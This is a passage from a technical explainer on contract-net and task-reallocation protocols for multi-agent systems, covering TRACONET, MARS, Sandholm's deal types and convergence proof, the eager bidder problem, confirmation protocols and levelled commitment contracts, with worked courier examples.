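Managers face the same uncertainty. Suppose the centre already holds X and bids €10 for Y, because it would be driving to that village anyway. It then gives X to another centre before its bid for Y wins. It must now make the trip for Y alone, which costs €55. Each decision was profitable when the centre made it, but the two together were not.

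Sandholm argues that letting contractors turn down awards would not solve this. The manager would have to keep the delivery in its own plan until the contractor confirmed, and its routes might change in the meantime so that the trade no longer suited it. Later protocols instead let agents withdraw for a fee.

Uncertainty over prices is also why TRACONET, unlike Smith's system, notifies losing bidders. Once a centre knows it has lost a bid, it can stop allowing for that delivery when it prices the next one. Sandholm considered letting bids lapse after a set time instead, but he saw no realistic way to set the limit because the time a manager needs to evaluate bids varies with its workload.

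### How announcements clogged the network

Before each bid, TRACONET checks that the centre could still make all its deliveries if this bid and every compatible pending one won, so a centre never promises more than its vehicles can carry. The network's main practical problem was that some centres received announcements faster than they could process them, because each check took longer the more bids a centre had open.

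The solution was to ignore announcements older than a certain limit. This did little harm, because a bid on an old announcement would probably have reached the manager after the award.

Other parts of the design also limit message traffic. Each program repeatedly runs its bidder, awarder, award taker and announcer, in that order, and sends at most one announcement per cycle. Each component handles only the messages that had arrived when it started, so a flood of messages cannot hold the program at one stage forever. A manager that receives no bids within a second, longer time limit drops the announcement and releases all its recipients.

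Because bids are binding, a centre must settle all outstanding bids before it leaves the network. It first releases all the centres that might have bid on its announcements. It then stops announcing and bidding, and waits until it has won or lost each of its own pending bids. It must do the same before replanning its routes from scratch, since replanning would invalidate the prices it has already quoted.

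### A week of deliveries

The test covered 771 deliveries and 77 vehicles. Each centre's program ran on its own workstation and went through 100 to 200 cycles in half an hour. Trading reduced total transport costs by 17% compared with the centres' separate plans.

The 17% saving is large, but it is measured against routes that were not optimal. Each centre had built its routes with a quick method that inserts deliveries into several routes in parallel. A delivery that fits badly into its route looks expensive to keep, so selling it appears to save a lot, even if better planning within the same centre would have saved as much. Some of the saving may therefore come from repairing poor routes. The figure also combines trades between the two companies with trades between centres of the same company, which the owner could have arranged without a market.

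Sandholm also compared two ways of running the negotiations. In one, centres could have many announcements and bids open at once. In the other, each could have only one announcement and one bid open at a time.

| | Many pending at once | One announcement and one bid at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in costs per cycle | Faster | Slower |
| Course of each centre's costs | Rose at times because of losing contracts | Fell steadily at every centre |
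| Cycles completed in the same time | Fewer | More |

With many bids open, centres sometimes had to accept awards that lost them money, though other contracts during the run partly offset these losses. Allowing many open bids was still faster when measured in cycles. The advantage was smaller in actual time because centres had more messages to process in each cycle and Sandholm had to set longer waiting times.

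The steady fall in the slower version was not guaranteed either, because a centre could still give away a delivery while its one bid was pending, and so make the mistake described earlier with X and Y. To prevent this, a centre would have to award deliveries only when it had no bid open, which would take even more cycles.

### How far trading falls short of the best plan

Sandholm did not calculate the best possible plan for the five centres, so the experiment does not show how much more they could have saved. The 17% saving is a little below the 20–30% that Gansterer and Hartl give as typical for joint planning with full information, but their figure refers to profits and comes from other networks.

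A better measure of the shortfall comes from MARS, a simulation of shipping companies built at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. *Cooperative Transportation Scheduling*, by Fischer, Müller and Pischel, describes how it assigns orders. Sandholm had considered making every vehicle an agent, but expected that so many agents would congest the network. In MARS, each truck is an agent that keeps its own route plan, and the company has no scheduler. When an order arrives, the company announces it to its trucks. Each truck bids its marginal cost and states how much of the load it can take, and the company chooses the bid with the lowest cost per unit. It can split a large order among several trucks.

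Fischer and colleagues tested the contract net on standard routing problems in which one company serves its customers from a single depot and some customers accept deliveries only at certain times. On the 25-order problems whose shortest possible routes were known, the contract net's routes were between 3% and 74% longer.

Fischer and colleagues consider these results comparable to those of approximate methods from operations research, the mathematical study of such planning problems. The upper end of the range is still a poor result for a problem with only 25 orders. The contract net's main weakness is that it assigns each order as it arrives, without regard to later ones. It produced better routes when orders arrived sorted by earliest delivery time than when they arrived in random order.

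### Repairing the plan by trading

MARS can improve on the first assignment with a procedure called simulated trading, which other researchers had developed for parallel computers. Over several rounds, the trucks offer to sell orders they hold and to buy orders from other trucks. A truck that offers an order for sale assumes the order will be sold and bases its later prices on the shorter route. The company acts as a stock exchange, collecting all the offers and looking for a set of trades that saves money overall.

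This can get the two couriers out of their €13 local optimum, even if they offer only one parcel at a time:

1. Courier A offers parcel 2, which would save it €2. Courier B would need €6 to deliver it, so this exchange would lose €4.
2. A then offers parcel 3. With parcel 2 already gone from its plan, this saves A €7. B, already driving out with parcel 2, can add parcel 3 for €2, so this exchange gains €5.
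3. The exchange accepts both, because together they save €1. It cannot accept only the second, since those prices assume that the first has taken place.

TRACONET would have stopped at the first of these trades, because a manager does not pay €6 to save €2. Simulated trading can continue past it because no agent is committed until the whole set of trades has been found. Sandholm had suggested a similar approach as future work, with agents exploring several contracts before committing to any.

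The procedure improved the contract net's routes in most of the tests, particularly when orders arrived in random sequence and when fewer customers had fixed delivery times. Fischer and colleagues speculate that contract nets in general do relatively better on tightly constrained problems, but they say this still needs confirmation.

The improvement requires some centralisation, since one party sees every offer. Finding the best set of exchanges can take exponential time, although the search was manageable in practice. Trading runs on a copy of each truck's plan, so the trucks always have a valid plan. If a new order arrives that does not fit, the company abandons the trading round and assigns the order in the usual way.

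Fischer and colleagues admit that specialised algorithms are more efficient on their test problems, in which nothing changes after planning starts, but they argue that MARS suits real transport, where conditions do change. A truck caught in a traffic jam can look for another route or, failing that, sell another truck an order that is not yet loaded. If the goods are already on board, the company has to ask the customer for more time. No standard test existed for changing conditions, and the random order of arrivals was only a partial substitute.

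### What selfishness adds to the cost

The extra distance of 3% to 74% came from assigning orders one after another and from each truck's approximate route planning. Selfishness did not cause it, because the trucks in the tests belonged to one company and accepted orders even when they were individually unprofitable.

Selfishness need not raise total cost if agents can pay each other and quote their true costs, because the trades that profit both sides are then the ones that lower total cost. The loss-making contracts in Sandholm's experiment came from outdated prices, which would have misled cooperative centres too. Without payments, selfishness can raise total cost, as it did for the couriers who could only swap parcels and ended up 42% above the minimum.

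Competing companies that can pay each other may still hide their costs or hold out for a better price. Fischer and colleagues expect the overall schedule to be "far from optimal" when the companies in MARS compete. Their comparison with the shortest routes includes only one company, so it does not test this expectation.

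## Sandholm's contract types and the proof of convergence

TRACONET's announcers offered single deliveries, or combinations chosen by rules of thumb, so its centres could stop at an allocation that only a different kind of exchange would have improved. In 1998 Sandholm worked out which kinds of exchange agents need so that they never stop too early. He distinguished five types of deal, any of which can include payments.

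| Deal | Sandholm's label | What changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task | O, for "original" | One agent passes one task to another. |
| Cluster | C | One agent passes two or more tasks to another. |
| Swap | S | Two agents exchange one task each. |
| Multi-agent | M | Several agents take part, and each passes at most one task to each of the others. |
| Combined | OCSM | Any number of tasks move among any number of agents. |

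### Allocations that only one type can improve

Each of the first four types can improve some allocations that the other three cannot. In Sandholm's example for cluster deals, one agent holds two tasks and the total cost is 5. Moving either task to the other agent raises the total to 6, but moving both lowers it to 3. This happens, for instance, if the first agent's cost is 5 for both tasks and 4 for either one, while the second's is 3 for both and 2 for either one. Moving one task saves the first agent 1 but costs the second 2. Moving both saves the first agent 5 and costs the second 3, so any price between 3 and 5 suits both agents. A swap is impossible because the second agent has no task to give in return.

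In the example for swaps, each of two agents holds one task and the total cost is 4. If either agent hands its task to the other, the total rises to 5, but if they exchange tasks, it falls to 2. These totals would result if each agent's cost were 2 for the task it starts with, 1 for the other task and 5 for both. A cluster deal cannot help because neither agent has two tasks to give.

A multi-agent deal is necessary when no two agents can reduce the total cost by themselves. Suppose three agents form a circle and hold one task each. Each agent's own task costs it 2, its right-hand neighbour's task would cost it 1, and its left-hand neighbour's would cost it 4. Any two tasks together would cost an agent 6. The total cost starts at 6. A single-task deal raises it to 8, and a swap between two agents raises it to 7, because one gets a task that costs it 1 and the other gets a task that costs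 it 4. If every agent takes over its right-hand neighbour's task at the same time, the total falls to 3.

Agents that can use all four types may still get stuck in an allocation that costs more than necessary. Suppose courier A has two parcels for the same street and courier B has one parcel for a village. Driving to the street costs A €6 and B €5, and a second parcel there adds €1. The village costs either of them €3, and going to both places adds €2 of overtime. The couriers' current total is €7 + €3 = €10. If A handed both of its parcels to B, the total would be €11, and every other single-task deal, cluster deal or swap is worse. But if A gives B both street parcels in return for the village parcel, the total falls to €9. This two-for-one exchange is a combined deal, which is not one of the four types.

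### Why combined deals end at the lowest cost

Sandholm proved that if agents may make any combined deal, every series of individually rational deals ends at an allocation with the lowest total cost. In the proof, c_i(X) is the cost to agent i of the tasks it holds in allocation X.

1. Every individually rational deal lowers the total cost, since payments cancel out.
2. The agents can therefore never return to an allocation they have left. With n agents and m tasks there are n^m allocations, so trading must stop after at most n^m − 1 deals.
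3. Suppose trading has stopped at X although a cheaper allocation Y exists. The step from X to Y is itself a combined deal, since a combined deal can move any tasks among any agents.
4. Let g be the total saving from this step and k the number of agents whose tasks it changes. Let each of them pay c_i(X) − c_i(Y) − g/k, or receive that amount if it is negative. The payments add up to zero and each agent gains g/k. The deal is individually rational, so trading cannot have stopped at X.

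The two couriers from the beginning can use this payment rule to go directly from their morning allocation, at €22, to the cheapest one, at €12. Courier A gives up parcels 2 and 3 for parcel 1, which cuts its cost from €12 to €4, and B's cost falls from €10 to €8. Together they save €10, so each should gain €5, and A pays B €3.

Whichever profitable deals the agents make, another remains until they reach the lowest total cost, so they never need to plan a sequence of deals or undo one. Each profitable deal lowers the total cost, and the couriers' eight allocations have only five different total costs, so the couriers can make at most four profitable deals in a row.

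### Forbidding one deal can block every route

Sandholm showed that no shorter list of deals gives the same guarantee, and Endriss and colleagues proved a precise version of this result.

For any combined deal that leads from an allocation X to an allocation Y, costs can be chosen so that it is the only profitable deal at X. Every agent has a cost of 0 for the set of tasks it holds in X and for the set it holds in Y, and a cost of 2 for any other set. The only exception is that one agent whose tasks the deal changes has a cost of 1 for its set in X. The total cost is then 1 at X and 0 at Y. In any other allocation, at least one agent holds a set that it has in neither X nor Y, so the total is at least 2. If the rules forbid the combined deal, agents that start at X cannot reach Y through other profitable deals, because every other step from X raises the total cost.

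These costs look odd, since an agent's cost might be higher for one task than for two. Adding a flat charge of 3 per task fixes this. Every extra task then raises an agent's cost, and the total cost of every allocation rises by the same amount, so the argument still works.

The theorem does not cover deals that combine separate trades between unrelated groups of agents. If A swaps with B while C swaps with D, the four can just as well make two deals, one after the other. Endriss and colleagues call such deals independently decomposable. Every other deal is indispensable for some set of costs, however many agents and tasks it involves. They also show that no smaller class of deals is enough even when preferences are as simple as each agent valuing every set of items at either 0 or 1.

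A designer who knows the agents' costs may still be able to do without most deals. The theorem applies when the designer must fix the rules before knowing the costs, which could take any form.

### What the proof assumes

Payments are essential to the fourth step of the proof. Without them, the couriers who could only swap parcels stopped at €17.

The agents must also accept every deal that benefits them, even if a better one might come later. Suppose courier X has a parcel that costs it €10 to deliver. Y could deliver it for €6 and Z for €2, and the two parties to any deal split the gain equally. If X passes the parcel to Y, each gains €2, and when Y passes it to Z, each gains €2 again. The parcel ends up with Z, as the theorem implies, and X has made €2. X would have made €4 by refusing Y and dealing directly with Z, so it has a reason to wait. But if Z never makes an offer, the parcel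 stays with X, which has the highest delivery cost.

The theorem therefore applies only to short-sighted agents. *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* (Dunne, 2005) defends this assumption. An agent that takes a loss now depends on others to propose the later deals that would make up for it, and they may not. Dunne compares this to a chain letter that asks the recipient to send $10 to each of five strangers and promises more money later, which most people ignore. An agent may also lack the computing power to foresee that an apparently useless item will become valuable. Combined deals avoid both problems by putting the losing step and the gain that justifies it into a single agreement.

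Finally, costs must not change between when agents calculate a deal and when they carry it out. TRACONET's pending bids broke this condition.

### When single-task deals are enough

If costs are additive, agents can reach the lowest total cost through single-task deals alone. Endriss and colleagues prove this for items with additive values, and the same reasoning applies to tasks. The total cost is the sum of what each task costs the agent holding it. If this sum is above its minimum, some agent holds a task that another could do at a lower cost. The other agent can take over that task for a payment that benefits both.

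When an agent's cost for each task doesn't depend on its other tasks, each sale moves a task to an agent that can do it at a lower cost, so with n agents a task can change hands at most n − 1 times. Ten agents with twenty tasks will reach the lowest total cost after at most 180 deals, whatever order they trade in. Translating separate documents at a fixed price per page comes close to meeting this condition, but making deliveries does not.

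### Deals without payment

Without payments, Endriss and colleagues can guarantee only a Pareto optimal allocation, and only if agents agree to any deal that helps someone and harms nobody. As before, each such deal lowers the total cost, so trading must stop. If it stopped at an allocation that was not Pareto optimal, another allocation would help someone and harm nobody, and the agents would agree to a deal to move to it.

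Agents must accept contracts that neither benefit nor harm them, because refusing these can block an improvement to the allocation. Suppose a courier passes a certain house every day and could deliver a parcel there at no extra cost. A colleague would save €4 by handing over the parcel but cannot pay the courier to take it. If the courier insists on a gain of its own, it refuses, and the colleague keeps the parcel even though the transfer would have left no one worse off.

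Agents can also reach the lowest total cost without payments if every task costs each agent either 0 or 1, regardless of the agent's other tasks. An agent with a task that costs it 1 can give the task to any agent for which it costs 0, without raising anyone's cost. Single-task deals are enough in this case, provided agents accept any deal that doesn't leave them worse off.

Agents can instead accept only deals that improve the position of the worst-off participant. Dunne cites a result by Ulle Endriss and Nicolas Maudet that if agents make such deals until none remains, the worst-off agent of the whole group ends up as well off as possible. The couriers who had no money stopped at €17, with costs of €11 for A and €6 for B. Under this rule, they would move parcel 2 from A to B and reach the €12 allocation, with costs of €4 and €8. The rule permits this deal because the higher of the two costs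 falls from €11 to €8, but a self-interested B would have no reason to follow the rule, since it would lose €2.

### How hard it is to find the right deal

A guarantee that covers all combined deals is hard to use because there are so many of them. Suppose ten couriers hold two parcels each. They can make 180 single-task deals, 180 swaps and 90 cluster deals, plus 1,920 rotations in which three couriers each pass on one parcel. There are 10^20 − 1 combined deals, one for every allocation other than the present one.

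Vidal points out in *Task Allocation Search* that combined deals always put the best allocation one step away. But finding that step means searching all possible allocations, the same problem a central planner would face. Smaller deals are much easier to find, but near the end of trading the agents may have to check a vast number of combined deals to find one that still lowers the cost, or to make sure that none exists.

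Reaching deals also takes communication. Endriss and Maudet separately consider the number of deals, the number of messages needed to agree on one deal, the richness of the language and the reasoning behind each message. For a single-task deal, one agent can name a task and a price, and the other can accept or refuse. A combined deal among ten agents has to specify what each receives and pays, and all ten have to agree. One large deal can replace a long series of small ones, but it is harder to find, describe and approve.

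For large networks, the end point may matter little in practice. TRACONET did not reach a local optimum even after hours of running, so how quickly costs fell mattered more than where they would have settled.

### How long a series of small deals can be

Agents that make only single-task deals may need an extremely long sequence of deals to reach the best allocation, if they reach it at all. Dunne shows how this can happen with two agents and four items. He uses items with values instead of tasks with costs, which changes only the sign. The table lists what agent A holds at each stage, and agent B holds the rest.

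| A's items | Joint value | Next profitable deal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | B passes item 1 to A |
| 1 | 2 | B passes item 3 to A |
| 1, 3 | 3 | B passes item 2 to A |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | A passes item 1 to B |
| 2, 3 | 5 | B passes item 4 to A |
| 2, 3, 4 | 6 | A passes item 3 to B |
| 2, 4 | 7 | B passes item 1 to A |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | none |

The other eight allocations all have a joint value of 0. At every stage, exactly one single-item deal raises the joint value, so the agents can follow only one sequence of deals. They need seven deals, and item 1 changes hands three times. A starts with nothing and ends with items 1, 2 and 4, so three transfers would have been enough if the agents had accepted temporary losses.

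Such routes have no shortcuts, because no two allocations on them are one transfer apart unless one directly follows the other. Mathematicians had studied such paths since the 1950s under the name "snake in the box". Dunne used their results to prove the bound of more than 315,000 deals for twenty items. The same bound holds for agents that trade without payments.

Dunne concedes that the values in this construction are highly artificial. In the example, A's third item can make everything the two agents own worthless. He also gives a bound for the more realistic case in which an extra item never makes a collection less valuable. For an even number m of items, where m is at least 14, some reallocations then need at least (77/128)·2^(m/2) − 3 single-item deals. For twenty items this is 613, far fewer than in the first construction but still many more than the twenty transfers that would be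 enough if the agents did not insist on a profit at every step.

Limiting how many agents can join a deal can have a similar effect. Dunne constructs reallocations that k agents can complete in one deal, but that take exponentially many profitable deals if each deal is limited to k − 1 agents. If the limit is k − 2, no series of profitable deals achieves them.

All these results concern the worst case. They rule out a general guarantee that small deals will lead to the best allocation quickly, but they don't indicate how long trading takes in a typical delivery network.

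### Predicting where trading will lead

Before choosing a set of rules, a designer might want to know whether profitable single-task deals can take the agents from their present allocation to a particular better one. In *Negotiation Can be as Hard as Planning*, Dunne and Chevaleyre prove that this question is PSPACE-complete, as is the same question for swaps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and computer scientists generally believe they are harder than NP-complete ones.

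To prove this, Dunne and Chevaleyre turn a computation into a series of trades. One agent's items represent the current state of a logic circuit, and a series of profitable single-item deals changes which items the agent holds, so that they represent the circuit's next state. Anyone who could always predict the outcome of the trading could therefore predict the result of the computation.

Two related questions differ in difficulty:

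- Can the agents reach a best allocation from where they are now? This is also PSPACE-complete.
- Will they end at a best allocation from every starting point, whichever profitable deals they choose? This is coNP-complete, which makes it probably easier.

The second question is easier because a single counterexample can show that the answer is no. The counterexample consists of an allocation from which no permitted deal is profitable, together with a cheaper allocation. When the rules allow only single-task deals, it is quick to check that none is profitable, since there are only (n − 1)m of them.

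Agents can trade without answering either question, simply by making profitable deals and seeing how far they get. The difficulty matters to a designer who wants to promise a good result in advance, and it weakens one of the arguments for trading over central planning. In a combinatorial auction, agents bid on whole bundles and an auctioneer finds the best combination of bids. That problem is NP-hard, but Endriss and colleagues note that good algorithms made such auctions practical around 2000. The case for trading therefore has to rest on other advantages, such as not needing an auctioneer that everyone trusts.

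### Which deals worked best in experiments

Martin Andersson and Sandholm took a practical approach and asked which types of deal give the best allocation in a limited time. Their agents resemble travelling salesmen who each plan a round trip and trade the places they have to visit.

They first tested each type by itself. The results depended on the ratio of agents to tasks:

- When there were many agents for the number of tasks, single-task deals reached the highest social welfare.
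- When there were few agents for the number of tasks, cluster deals did best.

A likely reason is that agents with only one or two tasks have little to bundle, while an agent with many tasks often has several in the same area. Single-task deals also produced the most agreements.

Andersson and Sandholm (2000), in *Contract type sequencing for reallocative negotiation*, then combined the types in different orders. According to Zhang, Collins and Barbu (2013), in *An Efficient Stochastic Clustering Auction for Heterogeneous Robotic Collaborative Teams*, the agents go through the possible deals in a fixed order and carry out each one that improves the allocation. For cluster deals, they try every pair of tasks, then every group of three, and so on. A multi-agent deal moves exactly three tasks among exactly three agents, which is narrower than Sandholm's theoretical definition.

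Sequences that mixed contract types reached significantly better allocations than any single type, and did so faster. The best sequences used only single-task and cluster deals, while swaps and multi-agent deals soon led to poor local optima. This may be partly because a swap leaves every agent with as many tasks as before, so swaps alone cannot correct an initial allocation that gives one agent too many.

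Andersson and Sandholm found that deals of a given type do not always become rarer as trading continues. Agents use up opportunities, but one deal can also make another profitable. When a courier takes on its first parcel for a village, for example, the next parcel for that village adds little to its delivery costs. Single-task deals are therefore worth trying again after a round of cluster deals, even if none was profitable before.

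These experiments support alternating single-task and cluster deals when a designer has limited time. They are consistent with the theorem that every contract type is sometimes necessary, because the theorem concerns a guarantee for all possible costs. Agents that only alternate these two types lack that guarantee and may stop at a local optimum. It is less certain how well the rule applies to tasks other than round trips.

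Zhang and colleagues compared a method that sometimes accepts a worse allocation against the combination of single-task and cluster deals. The method repeatedly picks two robots at random. Each robot links its tasks into a network and randomly cuts some links, with longer links more likely to be cut. Tasks that are still connected form a group. The method then proposes to transfer one group or swap two. The probability of accepting a proposal that raises the cost falls as the search goes on, and the method records the best allocation found so far.

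For robots of equal ability, this method reached costs similar to the standard's in far fewer rounds. In a version without a central auctioneer, costs also fell steadily but settled at a higher level. The method suits a team with a single owner, whose robots can accept a loss for a better result later. Self-interested agents would refuse such a loss unless someone paid them or they could later pay to leave a bad deal.

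## Many managers at once: repeated bidding, late commitment and paid withdrawal

Sandholm's convergence proof covers one deal at a time. In a large network, many managers announce tasks at once, and a contractor must answer some before hearing back from others. Smith's contractors queued the extra work they won, and TRACONET's centres sometimes lost money on it. The problem is worse when a contractor has no room for a second task.

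### A hundred managers and a hundred contractors

Schillo, Fischer and Knabe (2001), in *The Contract-Net with Confirmation Protocol*, imagine 100 managers with one task each and 100 contractors that can each do one task. The deadlines are too close together for a contractor to try one manager after another, so a cautious contractor bids for one task and reserves its capacity until it gets an answer.

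If each contractor picks its task at random, it passes over any given task with probability 0.99. All 100 contractors pass over that task with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The expected share of tasks that receive a bid is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

About 63 managers find a contractor. The other 37 receive no bids, while 37 contractors have reserved capacity for tasks that went to other contractors. The share stays close to 63% in larger networks with equal numbers of managers and contractors.

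Contractors could instead bid for all 100 tasks without reserving anything. If each manager then picks a bidder at random, the same calculation applies with the roles reversed. About 37 contractors win nothing, 37 win one task and 26 win two or more. About 37 tasks go to contractors that have no room for them, so this approach wastes just as much capacity, and contractors also break promises.

Schillo, Fischer and Kray (2001) named this dilemma in *The eager bidder problem*. They compared several remedies and concluded that none is best in every setting.

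The simplest remedy is to announce the leftover tasks again. If the unsuccessful contractors bid at random for the remaining tasks, a second round raises the number of assigned tasks to about 87 and a third to about 95. But each round takes time because the managers must wait for another deadline.

Another remedy is to overbook, as airlines do. A contractor estimates from past results how many of its bids will win and submits more bids than it has room for. Suppose one bid in ten wins, independently of the others, and the contractor accepts a 5% risk of winning more tasks than it can take. With room for 100 tasks, it can have about 850 bids open and expect to fill 85 places. With room for only one task, it can have three bids open, and it wins nothing 73% of the time. Overbooking therefore suits large contractors much better than small ones. It also needs data collected over a long period.

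### Confirming before committing

Schillo, Fischer and Knabe's own solution is to postpone the commitment. Their protocol adds a confirmation step to the FIPA standard:

1. The manager sends a call for proposals, and contractors bid or refuse. A bid does not commit the contractor, so it need not reserve any capacity.
2. After the deadline, the manager ranks the bids and asks the best bidder whether it can still do the task.
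3. The contractor agrees or refuses. It commits itself only by agreeing.
4. If the contractor refuses, or does not reply before a second deadline, the manager asks the next bidder on its list.
5. Once a contractor agrees, the manager sends it the award and rejects the bidders it has not asked.

Allowing refusals adds relatively few messages, although Smith had decided against them to avoid the extra messages. If n contractors bid and the manager asks k of them before one agrees, the exchange takes 3n + k + 2 messages, including the final report, compared with 3n + 1 under the FIPA standard.

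| Outcome with 50 bidders | Number of messages |
|---|---|
| FIPA standard, without confirmation | 151 |
| The first contractor asked agrees | 153 |
| The last contractor asked agrees | 202 |
| Every contractor refuses | 200 |

Schillo and colleagues give the worst case as 2n extra messages, or 100 here. That figure includes the confirmation requests and replies but doesn't subtract the rejections that the manager no longer has to send.

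Confirmation solves the problem of the 100 managers completely. Every contractor can bid for all 100 tasks, agree to the first request and refuse the rest. While any task is unassigned, at least one contractor is free, so every manager eventually finds one. If the managers take turns and ask contractors in random order, they need about four requests per task on average, which adds less than 2% to the total number of messages. The delay is uneven, however, because the last manager has to ask about 50 contractors, on average, before it reaches the only one still free.

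A contractor may represent a group of agents and base its bid on the best offer within the group. By the time the manager asks for confirmation, the member that made the offer may be busy, although another could do the task for slightly more. Under the basic protocol, the contractor has to refuse. Schillo and colleagues let it make a second, binding proposal instead, which the manager compares with the other bids. If the manager rejects this proposal, the contractor releases the member it had reserved.

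Confirmation works best among cooperative agents. A self-interested contractor loses nothing by refusing, so it could bid for every task and agree only if nothing better has come up. The manager's list of bids would then be a poor guide to who will do the work.

### Provisional bids and repeated rounds

The extended contract net protocol, published in 2004, divides negotiation into a provisional and a definitive phase. Contractors first make provisional bids. The manager provisionally accepts the best one and provisionally rejects the others, and the rejected contractors may improve their bids. The contractor in the lead then makes a definitive bid, which the manager can definitively accept. Until then, contractors can take part in several negotiations and update their bids as their circumstances change. The protocol also detects crashed agents, so that the others do not wait for them indefinitely.

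In the confirmation protocol, "multiple bidding" means that one contractor has bids open for several tasks at once. In the extended contract net, the term also covers a contractor bidding several times for the same task.

Hitachi used the term only in the second sense when it proposed a protocol to FIPA in 1997. In *Multi-Bidding Auction Protocol*, Yasunobu, Yokomura and colleagues describe an auctioneer that registers buyers, checks who is present and then announces a price. Each buyer replies with the quantity it wants at that price, and the process can repeat before the auctioneer distributes the goods.

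Buyers can see one another's bids and reconsider their own as the auction proceeds. Yasunobu and colleagues regard this as less risky than making a single bid without knowing what others have offered. Repeated bidding gives fast agents an advantage over slow ones, but single bids are more open to collusion. They demonstrated the protocol with a flower market. The protocol does not solve the eager bidder problem, because a buyer in several auctions at once can still win more than it wants.

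In *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing*, Lajili and Brahmi (2026) tested whether repeated bidding rounds for the same task help when many managers compete for capacity. Their simulated agents represent clusters of computers that process continuous data, such as heart readings, surveillance video and emergency alarms. An overloaded cluster acts as a manager and looks for another cluster to take over a task.

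In the single-round version, managers collect bids once and then award the tasks. In the multi-round version, a manager first discards bids from clusters that lack the capacity or cannot meet the deadline. If the remaining bids are close or uncertain, it gives those bidders more information and asks them to revise their bids, for up to three rounds in total. The table compares the two versions when several managers made requests at the same time.

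| Agents and requests | Conflicts resolved: one round | Conflicts resolved: several rounds | Messages: one round | Messages: several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 3 requests | 0% | 100% | 12 | 24 |
| 10 agents, 6 requests | 0% | 90% | 54 | 108 |
| 20 agents, 12 requests | 0% | 86% | 216 | 430 |

With a single round, 20%, 10% and 5% of the clusters received more work than they could handle. That is one cluster in each setting, which suggests that the managers all chose the same apparently attractive cluster. With several rounds, no cluster was overloaded.

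The improvement may have come from reserving capacity rather than from the revised bids. The multi-round version also reserved capacity after each award so that later managers could not assign it again. A single-round protocol that did the same might have avoided much of the overload, but Lajili and Brahmi did not test one.

They also simulated an unexpected rise in workload. Repeated rounds reduced the share of periods with missed deadlines from 53% to 37%, but doubled the number of messages and slightly lowered the overall utility score. When a language model helped to interpret and revise the bids, the share fell to 3%. That version also had access to written warnings that the others lacked, so the language model may not account for all of the improvement.

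### Paying to leave a contract

A contractor may receive a much better offer after it has confirmed. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose contracts that either side can leave by paying the other a penalty. They call this levelled commitment, because a higher penalty makes the commitment stronger. The two sides fix both penalties when they make the contract. If the penalties are high enough, neither side will ever leave, so the contract is effectively binding.

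Suppose a manager agrees to pay a contractor €52.50 for a delivery. The manager can withdraw by paying a €30 penalty, and the contractor by paying €20. Another customer then offers the contractor €100 for a job that takes place at the same time as the delivery. If the contractor withdraws, it earns €80 after the penalty, €27.50 more than it would have earned from the delivery. The manager must find another contractor but has the €20 to put towards the cost.

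The manager can also withdraw from the contract by paying a penalty. If another contractor offers to make the delivery for €15, the manager pays €45 in total, including the penalty, and saves €7.50.

Smith's managers could already cancel a contract without paying anything. Cooperative contractors did not mind the wasted work, but self-interested ones would want compensation.

The two sides could also list in advance the events that would change or end their contract. Sandholm and Lesser see three problems with this. The agents may not be able to foresee all the relevant events, and the number of possible combinations of events grows very quickly. If only one side can observe an event, that side may lie about it. A penalty avoids these problems because an agent that pays to leave does not have to give a reason.

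Levelled commitment also makes bidding easier. Before every bid, TRACONET had to check that a centre could still make all its deliveries if its pending bids won, and these checks congested the network. If an agent can withdraw later, it can bid on a rough estimate and do the full calculation only if it wins.

An agent can also take on a task at a loss, hoping to win a second task that makes up for the loss. Courier B could accept parcel 2 from courier A and then try to get parcel 3. If A did not hand over parcel 3, B could pay the penalty and return parcel 2. This option could let the couriers get past their €13 local optimum while still trading single parcels, if B thought the risk worth taking.

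### Waiting for the other side to leave

A self-interested contractor may delay leaving a contract even when another offer is worth more after paying the penalty. In the example, that means any offer above €72.50. The contractor may wait because, if the manager leaves first, the contractor pays nothing and receives €30.

Sandholm and Lesser analyse this contract. They assume that the manager's best alternative price is equally likely to be anywhere between €0 and €100, and the contractor's best alternative offer anywhere between €0 and €110. Each side sees only its own alternative, and the contractor must announce first whether it is leaving.

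If the contractor stays, the manager leaves when its alternative costs less than €22.50, which has a probability of 22.5%. A contractor with an alternative offer of €80, for instance, can then compare leaving with staying, which gives it a 22.5% chance of €110 and a 77.5% chance of €52.50.

| Alternative offer (€) | Earnings if the contractor leaves (€) | Expected earnings if it stays (€) |
|---|---|---|
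| 80 | 60 | 65.44 |
| 100 | 80 | 69.94 |

The contractor therefore turns down €80 but accepts €100. Staying and leaving are equally good at an offer of about €87, so the contractor stays in the contract for any offer between €72.50 and €87, even though leaving would earn it more than the contract price.

The contract still benefits both sides. Without it, the manager expects to pay €50 and the contractor expects to earn €55, so no binding price could suit both. With the levelled contract, the manager expects to pay about €45.80 and the contractor expects to earn about €61.70, a combined gain of €10.90. If the contractor left whenever an offer exceeded €72.50, the combined gain would be about €12.80, so waiting costs them about 15% of the possible gain.

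When both sides must decide at the same time, each has a reason to wait. Sandholm and Lesser calculate the effect for the same price, with penalties of €26.25 for the manager and €30 for the contractor. If both must pay when both leave, the manager leaves only for an alternative below €20.50, rather than €26.25, and the contractor only for one above €90.24, rather than €82.50. Both still do better than they would without a contract.

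### When a penalty is better than a binding contract

Sandholm and Lesser prove that a levelled contract can often improve on a binding one for both sides. It is enough that the contractor's possible offers have an upper limit and that the manager has some chance of finding an alternative that costs less than the contractor expects to earn elsewhere.

Suppose a binding contract has a price of €60, and the contractor could expect to earn €55 elsewhere. The manager's best alternative is equally likely to cost anything from €40 to €100. The proof shows how to construct a better contract:

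1. Raise the price slightly, to €61.
2. Set the contractor's penalty so high that it never leaves.
3. Set the manager's penalty at €6. If the manager leaves, the contractor receives €6 and can expect to earn €55 elsewhere, which again makes €61.
4. The manager now leaves whenever its alternative costs less than €55. This happens a quarter of the time, and the alternative then costs €47.50 on average, or €53.50 with the penalty.

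The manager's expected cost is 0.25 × €53.50 + 0.75 × €61, or about €59.10. The manager saves about €0.90 compared with the binding contract, and the contractor gains €1. The same argument applies with the roles reversed if the contractor may receive an offer higher than the manager's expected alternative cost, provided that cost has a lower limit.

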